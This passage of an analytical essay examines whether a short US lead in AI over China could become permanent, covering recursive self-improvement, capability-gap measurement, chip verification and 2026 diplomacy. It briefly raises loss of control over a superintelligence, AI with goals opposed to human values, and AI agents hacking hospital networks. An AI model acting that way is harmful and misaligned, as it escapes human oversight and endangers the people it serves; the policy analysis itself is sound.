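These ratios depend on how capability is measured, and Ord points out that researchers have no agreed scale. On the usual chess rating scale, for example, computers have improved by a roughly steady number of points a year. But that scale is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which they have improved exponentially. If analysts counted each doubling of AI capability as one point, a 64-fold lead would be a six-point lead.

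An AI that makes one mistake in 6,400 tasks has an error rate 64 times lower than an AI that makes one in 100, but its success rate is only about one percentage point higher, at 99.98 percent instead of 99 percent. That difference would hardly matter for sorting satellite pictures that an officer will check anyway, though it might determine whether a long, unsupervised cyberattack works.

Military power also depends on ships, fuel, factories and trained crews, and none of these grows 64-fold when a model improves 64-fold. The ratios therefore don't predict who would win a conflict, but they do show that a fixed delay becomes a larger gap when progress is faster, whatever the scale.

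### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The second step requires AI to speed up the research that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. Even if AI did all the research, the acceleration would fade if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

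Their test requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms become more efficient, which they estimate at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.) The third is how much each added point on the index raises research productivity. Given the first two values, each point has to raise productivity by more than about 15 percent.

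Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt that gains have been that large. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that was true, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent.

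Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That would be a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

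The feedback therefore doesn't seem strong enough yet, but an average over 16 points may not show a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The AI companies' own figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, have also risen. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers added each day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When it compared research decisions made by AI and by people, its 2025 models did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding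 had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures discoveries. More code may only mean longer programs, and a 100-fold rise is less impressive if the share began near zero. The companies also sell the products they are praising. Workers can misjudge how much AI helps them, too. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

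AI may also speed up some parts of research and leave others as slow as before. If a training method has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one stage needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by only about half. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI could improve the other stage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models three other limits on progress: some of each gain is lost between the laboratory and a working successor, improvements get harder near the frontier, and each one takes time to make research more productive.

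Experiments are another possible bottleneck, since they need chips as well as ideas. In 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If chips limit how fast AI can do research, the United States may keep its lead even if China gets equally good AI researchers, because it has far more computing power. But the same limit would slow the American intelligence explosion.

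Researchers at Forethought are more optimistic about how fast AI would progress once it can do all AI research. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years of progress at the recent pace in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. At three times the recent pace, a six-month lag equals a year and a half of recent progress, and at ten times it equals five years. Forethought expects software to become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, so the leader could make a lot more progress before slowing down.

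These forecasts start from full automation, so they don't conflict with the finding that today's feedback is too weak. They also rest on guesses about how hard later improvements will be, and Ord thinks measurements taken along the way can't resolve that uncertainty. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it might still level off soon, so a government could be well into an intelligence explosion without knowing whether its lead would last.

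### Turning better AI into power

The most direct route from better AI to a decisive advantage is military, and the main obstacle is nuclear weapons. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which may still require large sacrifices to use, from what he calls an overwhelming advantage, which lets a country get its way with almost none. A merely decisive advantage might not be worth using, because subduing China could take resources away from America's own rapid growth, end profitable trade and put some American cities at risk. A president might reasonably leave China alone, which would give it time to recover.

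Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country could win without fighting. Today, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same percentage rate. After AGI, a country could use its output to make more robots and AI workers, which would produce more output. If larger economies then grew faster than smaller ones, the largest could keep widening its lead over the rest.

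For example, two trading blocs might start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, each growing at a rate proportional to its size. If the larger would reach its limiting date in 30 years, the smaller would reach its own in 45. The larger bloc's share would rise to 71 percent after 20 years and 94 percent after 29.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country had the same technology, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. It thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable change would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

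No country makes everything it needs, and giving up foreign chip-making machines would be expensive. Forethought expects that a leading country could bear the cost if its economy were doubling every year or faster. The country might also decouple gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade on terms that kept it ahead.

Most economists do not expect growth like this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave only a 14 percent chance to an exceptionally rapid advance in AI by 2030. According to a RAND model, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one of two equal economies kept up that advantage for 20 years, it would be about twice as large as the other. That would greatly change the balance of power, but the smaller country could still resist.

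A lead in AI may also give a country little advantage in making physical goods. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A country could then be far ahead in writing software but only slightly ahead in building ships. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if military strength still depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robots improve slowly, the leader may not be able to build what it needs before its rival catches up.

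### How leads wear away

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance in AI would be decisive. They suggest that dominance may depend on how far ahead a country is. If AI capability rises through a series of levels, AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to race seem to imagine instead that reaching a certain level brings dominance over every country below it, even one just a level behind. Delaney agrees that there is no finish line, and thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI is always nearly as good as America's.

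The faster AI progresses, the shorter the lead a country would need. If AI climbs one level a month, a country needs a 15-month lead to be 15 levels ahead. If it climbs one level a week, a six-month lead puts the country 26 levels ahead.

A country that falls behind can also shorten the delay by stealing technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which leading AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would keep out a determined effort by the most capable governments, and no company could reach it within a few months. China could also keep training its models on the outputs of American ones. Forethought notes that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how the model improved with more computing power to think with, made similar models much easier to build.

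A country doesn't need spies to get openly published models, because anyone can download and run them. As long as companies keep publishing them, these models limit how far behind a country can fall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the number of open models near the frontier as a sign that governments are not yet in a real race. This suggests that a government trying to lock in its lead would stop its companies from releasing such models.

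Companies also spread technology by selling it abroad. After AGI, American companies would have plenty of AI systems to sell that can do research and engineering, but most of the world's workers, mines and factories would still be in other countries. Forethought imagines American AI showing workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but that would cost American companies much of their income and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

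American policy currently favours exporting AI technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest, but it seeks American dominance partly through technology exports. Exports can make customers dependent on the United States, especially if American companies run the models and can cut off access. But they also give other countries hardware to reverse-engineer and model outputs to train on. A government that wanted a permanent lead would therefore probably have to export less.

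Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from doubts like these that racing is worth less than its supporters think. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their better argument is that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, which the example leaves out.

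### Why copying might not be enough

All these ways of catching up take time, and a given delay matters more as progress speeds up. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of technology happen at a human pace, while an intelligence explosion would not. A rival that needs six months to steal a model and put it to use is still six months behind. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable as that rival, and cutting the delay to one month would reduce the ratio to 2. The commenter also expects the leader to become much harder to hack as its AI gets better at defence.

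Stolen models are also less useful to a country without enough chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. An American model might do the work of a million researchers in American data centres but only a hundred thousand in Chinese ones. The United States would then develop the next generation of models sooner, and China would have to steal those too.

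Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would produce a permanent winner. A country can hold an advantage only if it controls its AI, and haste makes control less likely. The country that is behind would gain little from its rival's loss of control, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both.

Forethought tentatively thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It expects that the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their chip controls to hold back authoritarian countries. This would be a narrower lock-in, keeping China behind while dozens of other countries shared the technology. It would also be hard to maintain, because each ally would have to keep turning down Chinese customers.

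A six-month lead in AI seems unlikely to become permanent by itself. Permanence becomes a serious possibility if AI research accelerates sharply, the leader has many more chips, and its government restricts access before rivals can copy what they need. The acceleration matters most because it might make even a small lead enough. Without it, a rival that copies or steals has years to catch up.

### A winner without rivals

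Permanent victory might endanger even the winner's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman fear for the winner's democracy, and the political theorist Daniel Deudney and his coauthor Singh also consider a victor without rivals dangerous in itself.

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. A president who ignored an election would still need soldiers to follow orders and taxpayers to go to work. An AI that could do the work of both groups would remove that check. Forethought describes how a small group might stage a coup and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a temporary gain in power could let political elites capture a country's institutions.

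Dominance abroad and dictatorship at home might support each other. An elected American government would struggle to ban its companies from selling AI to friendly democracies, because the companies would lobby against the ban and many voters would dislike it. A small group that had seized power could ignore that opposition. Forethought lists such a coup as one way a country might come to make the effort that lock-in requires.

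The winners might also turn on each other. In another of Forethought's examples, 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop any group from breaking away. Everyone's safety would then depend on who controlled the government.

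Competition with another great power sometimes restrains how a government treats its own people, because it gives the government some reason to care what outsiders think. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was supplying material for communist propaganda, and used this as an argument against segregated schools. But such competition does not reliably protect liberty. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also helped Senator Joseph McCarthy ruin the careers of innocent people.

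Good technical safety work would not remove these dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could lead to catastrophe, and only one involves an AI whose goals conflict with human values. People might also misuse an obedient AI, or gradually hand it so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. Either could happen long after one country had won the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention the philosopher William MacAskill's worry that a hasty race could permanently fix values that later generations would have improved.

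People who favour a lead answer that a permanent Chinese victory would be worse. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, the usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use its dominance to end free elections, spread human-rights abuses and make totalitarian control permanent. This is persuasive as a comparison, because the Chinese Communist Party already governs without free elections, independent courts or a free press, while all three would have to fail in the United States before an American victory became a tyranny.

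The comparison does not settle whether to race, because most advocates of parity want neither country to win. Someone might rate a shared future at 0, a permanent American victory at −20 because of the danger of abuse, and a permanent Chinese victory at −100. If an American sprint has a 50 percent chance of leading to a permanent American victory and a 5 percent chance of leading to a Chinese one, its expected score is −15. Restraint is better, at −10, if it leaves a 10 percent chance of a permanent Chinese victory and no chance of an American one. But if the chance of a Chinese victory under restraint is 20 percent, restraint scores −20 and the sprint is better.

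These figures leave out the risks of war and loss of control, which would make racing look worse if counted. By these figures, a person can fear unchecked American power and still want the United States to race. The choice depends largely on how likely China is to gain a permanent lead if the United States doesn't seek one.

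## Whether parity can be measured and verified

China's chance of gaining a permanent lead depends partly on how far behind it is now. Independent estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones, but individual tests show anything from no gap to a very wide one. To hold each other to parity, the two governments would have to agree on what to compare and have a way to check each other's figures.

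### How large the gap is

Analysts usually state the gap in months. They score a Chinese model on a set of tests, find the American model that got about the same score, and count the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this in April for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then. It used tests of hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

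CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations that places each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale. The chance of success depends only on the distance between them, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. V4's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

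DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. V4 did well on the tests DeepSeek reported and worse on others, including some that CAISI had kept private so that developers could not train for them. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests in advance. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, so close to the maximum that the contest could show little difference between them. V4 solved 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent.

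The table adds two later models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The figures for GLM-5.2 are derived from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

| Chinese model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | about 8 |
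| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate from July, four to seven months on hacking tasks for two Chinese models, falls in the same range.

The gap may have widened late in the year. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could reach nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. On the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

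### Why the estimates differ

Whether Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, matches the top American models depends heavily on the test. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The evaluator Arena ranked it above the top American models at designing the visible parts of websites. The day after the release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

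A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in about 20. These results are preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network, but they would still matter more to a military than Kimi K3's ability to build websites.

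Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, may explain some of the unevenness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it could account for the weak hacking results. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, so their public models provide fewer examples to learn from. If distillation is the cause, it could bring China close to parity in everyday work while leaving a larger gap in some military skills. A Chinese model's score would also partly reflect American research. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

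Release dates also don't show how long a company has been using a model internally. If American companies use a new model for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for one, a six-month gap between public models means a nine-month gap between models in internal use. Outsiders would know even less about a model that either country's armed forces had built for themselves.

The measured gap also depends on timing, and it will look small just after a big Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released newer models.

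Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. That 2.3-point difference puts DeepSeek a little over two months behind if the best LiveBench score rises by a point a month, but about seven months behind if it rises by a point every three months.

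Measuring the gap in months is therefore more useful than measuring it in percentages. About six months is a reasonable estimate for models that anyone can buy or download, but it is a poor guide to any single military capability or to what the laboratories have not released.

Better tests would not settle how small a gap has to be to count as parity, or how large a lead has to be to count as safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. Qian thinks anxiety about the US lead has little to do with measured capability, since evaluations have shown Chinese models behind for a year while commentators kept saying that China was catching up.

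### What would have to be equal

Good models are only one source of the power to dictate terms to another country, and the table compares several. The computing shares are Epoch AI's estimates for the large clusters it could track, and the figures for people using AI are Microsoft's. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the manufacturing shares come from World Bank data.

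| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model, Artificial Analysis index, late 2026 | 65 | 47 |
| Share of AI computing in tracked clusters, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | about 28% | about 16% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | about 17% | about 28% |

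These figures vary in quality. Epoch's data cover only part of the world's computing power, and Parrack's more recent estimate is that the United States has nine times China's computing power, not five. Microsoft has better data on countries where people use its products, so it may undercount China. Military use is the hardest to compare. The Pentagon asked for about $13 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but China publishes no equivalent figure, and spending doesn't show how well either country's officers use the systems.

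In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that equal models could leave China ahead. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, he wrote, both countries would have AI that rapidly advanced science and technology. But China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has the larger industrial base, so it might turn parity in AI into a commanding lead in everything else. He concluded that the United States should deny China the chips. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

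Equal AI would make China's industrial lead more important only if AI shifted competition towards things factories make, such as drones, or if China put its models to work faster. If AI simply doubled the output of every factory in both countries, China would still make about 1.6 times as much as the United States, as it does now. Both conditions are plausible. For example, a country that could design a new drone in a day would be limited mainly by how many it could build. But the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea together have about the same share of world manufacturing as China, although none of the three allies is certain to join a war over Taiwan.

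If Amodei is right, a balance of power might require the United States to have better models than China. Chinese officials could use the same reasoning to claim that China needs the larger industrial base because America has more computing power. Each side would then see an agreement to equalise only models as a demand to give up its own advantage while the other side kept its advantage.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, draws a different conclusion in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). He expects each country to lead in some fields and trail in others. The table supports him so far. China installs nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, almost the reverse of Parrack's ratio for computing power. If this continues, the two countries could be at rough parity overall without being equal in any single field. That would support those who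 expect neither side to win, but it would make a formal balance harder to define, because negotiators would have to agree on how to weigh an advantage in data centres against one in shipyards.

A split could also end suddenly if one domain turned out to matter far more than the rest. Believers in a decisive lead think AI research is such a domain, since it could improve everything else.

Comparisons across domains are also easy to get wrong. Qian lists three common errors about China: treating ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and single examples as typical. For example, in 2025 the Chinese government set a target of 70 percent adoption of certain AI tools by 2027. Reporting that target as a forecast would make China look far ahead of the United States in deployment, although Microsoft's figures suggest it is behind.

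### What inspectors could count

The first nuclear arms treaties limited things that satellites could photograph. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes but left out warheads, which no satellite could see, and both superpowers then put more warheads on each missile. An AI agreement would probably have the same weakness, because it would limit chips or data centres and the competition would move to software.

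**Chips** are the easiest place to start because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies depend on a handful of suppliers for machines and memory. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, but tracking them afterwards is harder because smugglers can carry them across a border in ordinary luggage. China is also trying to build its own supply, which a system for tracking American chips would miss. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best the United States lets them buy, because they want to develop Chinese ones.

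Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. But an inspector cannot tell from their location who is using them. Until Washington tightened its rules on 16 November, Chinese developers could rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, so a count of data centres in China would have understated the computing power they could use.

Large training runs keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, so an inspector with access to a site's power and network records might recognise one. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers. A developer could also spread the work over several sites.

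Algorithms may leave no physical trace. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a country two years ahead in algorithms could match a rival with nine times as many chips. The idea behind such a gain might fit in a short memo, and inspectors could count every chip in both countries without detecting it.

**Finished models** are easy to hide as well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fit on a portable hard drive. Inspectors would find it very hard to prove that no secret copy existed, or that a laboratory was not using a stronger model internally.

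With good access, inspectors could estimate a rough upper limit on what a country can train, but they could not confirm that two countries' models were equally good. An agreement to cap computing power is therefore much easier to check than an agreement to maintain parity.

### Guarantees built into chips

Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to make such checks possible without inspectors reading anyone's code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which each AI chip would carry a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor could let others verify what the chip had done and what it would do. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, for instance, the processor might record how much calculation its chip had contributed to a run and sign the record with a cryptographic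 key. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model. The processor might also block its chip from joining a run that broke the limit, and it would disable the device if someone tried to open it.

Neither country would trust a processor designed by the other alone. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed building location tracking into exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed backdoors in one of its products. Nvidia denied there were any. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other, or that each could supply its own, with everything passing through both processors and the device locking if their outputs differed. Adding the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Both sides would still have to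 trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, which they might achieve by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie propose placing inspectors from each bloc in the factories, sending chips to randomly chosen test sites, and examining about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If a detailed examination always exposes an altered device, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one when a government slips 1,000 into production. The chance falls to about 10 percent for 100 altered devices and 0.1 percent for one. Secretly training a large model would take many altered chips, so sampling gives some protection against it. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.

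The technology is still immature. Some components exist, including open-source security chips and the tamper protection in commercial products, but manufacturers designed most of them for lower stakes than a treaty between nuclear powers. Aarne and Petrie, who wrote the report for a British government research agency, expect early versions to be improvised and unsuitable for long-term international use. They think a basic system could expand relatively quickly, but very high assurance would take longer. The system would need an international body to set standards and keep a register of chips, and no such body exists. The agreement would also have to deal with all the powerful chips companies bought before the guarantees were ready.

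Even perfect guarantees would cover only the chips that carry them. They could show that a registered data centre had kept to an agreed limit, but could not reveal a better algorithm or an unregistered data centre. Aarne and Petrie therefore want national intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations, as they do with nuclear programmes.

### When openness reassures and when it alarms

Accurate information may alarm a government that is far behind, although it calms one that wrongly fears it is. Suppose Chinese leaders think they are equally likely to be 3 or 15 months behind, and would sabotage American AI only if they expected to be more than a year behind. Without better information, they expect to be nine months behind, so they wait. If the United States opens its laboratories to them, there is an even chance that they learn the gap is 15 months and carry out the sabotage.

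More nervous leaders might attack if they expected to be more than six months behind. Without better information they would attack, but an inspection would give them an even chance of learning that the gap was only three months. So openness is most useful when a rival is already close to attacking and the truth is reassuring. If the two countries are at parity, the truth usually is reassuring, apart from its effect on haste in the race models. Parity is therefore easier to verify than a large lead, because both sides have less to fear from what an inspection would find.

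The leader also has to worry about what inspectors might learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal enough to weaken the country that accepts them. AI is an extreme case of this problem. An inspector who understood how a laboratory trained its best model could help a rival copy it, and a detailed map of data centres would help anyone planning the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Hardware guarantees could reduce the problem, because a processor can confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing how the model works.

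Mythos is a recent example of bad news that did not lead to an attack. Chinese developers had not yet matched the Anthropic model at finding software flaws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the model alarmed both capitals, and officials began discussing an emergency channel. That is encouraging, but Mythos gave Anthropic a lead of only months in one skill, and the reaction to a larger and more lasting advantage could be different.

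### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Earlier talks achieved little. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but announced no way to verify compliance.

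In September 2026 the two governments agreed to the incident channel and to the dialogue, in which they would "exchange views on risks and benefits." Their published wording is nearly the same, though the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council called it AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

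In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says the channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

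The dialogue has come closest to measurement with a plan to compare testing methods. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Shared methods would be useful even without inspections. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed by six months about the same model, and if both governments used the same tests, they could at least compare their results directly. But CAISI's duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI, so Beijing is unlikely to accept its results as neutral. Exchanging methods also wouldn't give either country access to the other's unreleased models.

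The leaders' agreement on human involvement in military AI is even harder to check. In Bessent's account, it covers only "major" military operations, and each side can interpret "major" as it likes. Xi's call for human control, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. An outsider could not tell whether an officer had seriously considered an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

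Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks America's lead and China's belief that it can still catch up make cooperation harder. Goldstein and Salib argued that a close race gives both countries more reason to cooperate. McGuire's view better fits the talks so far, in which neither side has offered to limit anything it thinks might help it win.

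The incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's network, Beijing could decide whether to tell Washington. A verification agreement would have to give American inspectors some way to find out even if Beijing stayed silent, and give Chinese inspectors the same access to American laboratories. By late November 2026, neither government had publicly proposed such an agreement.
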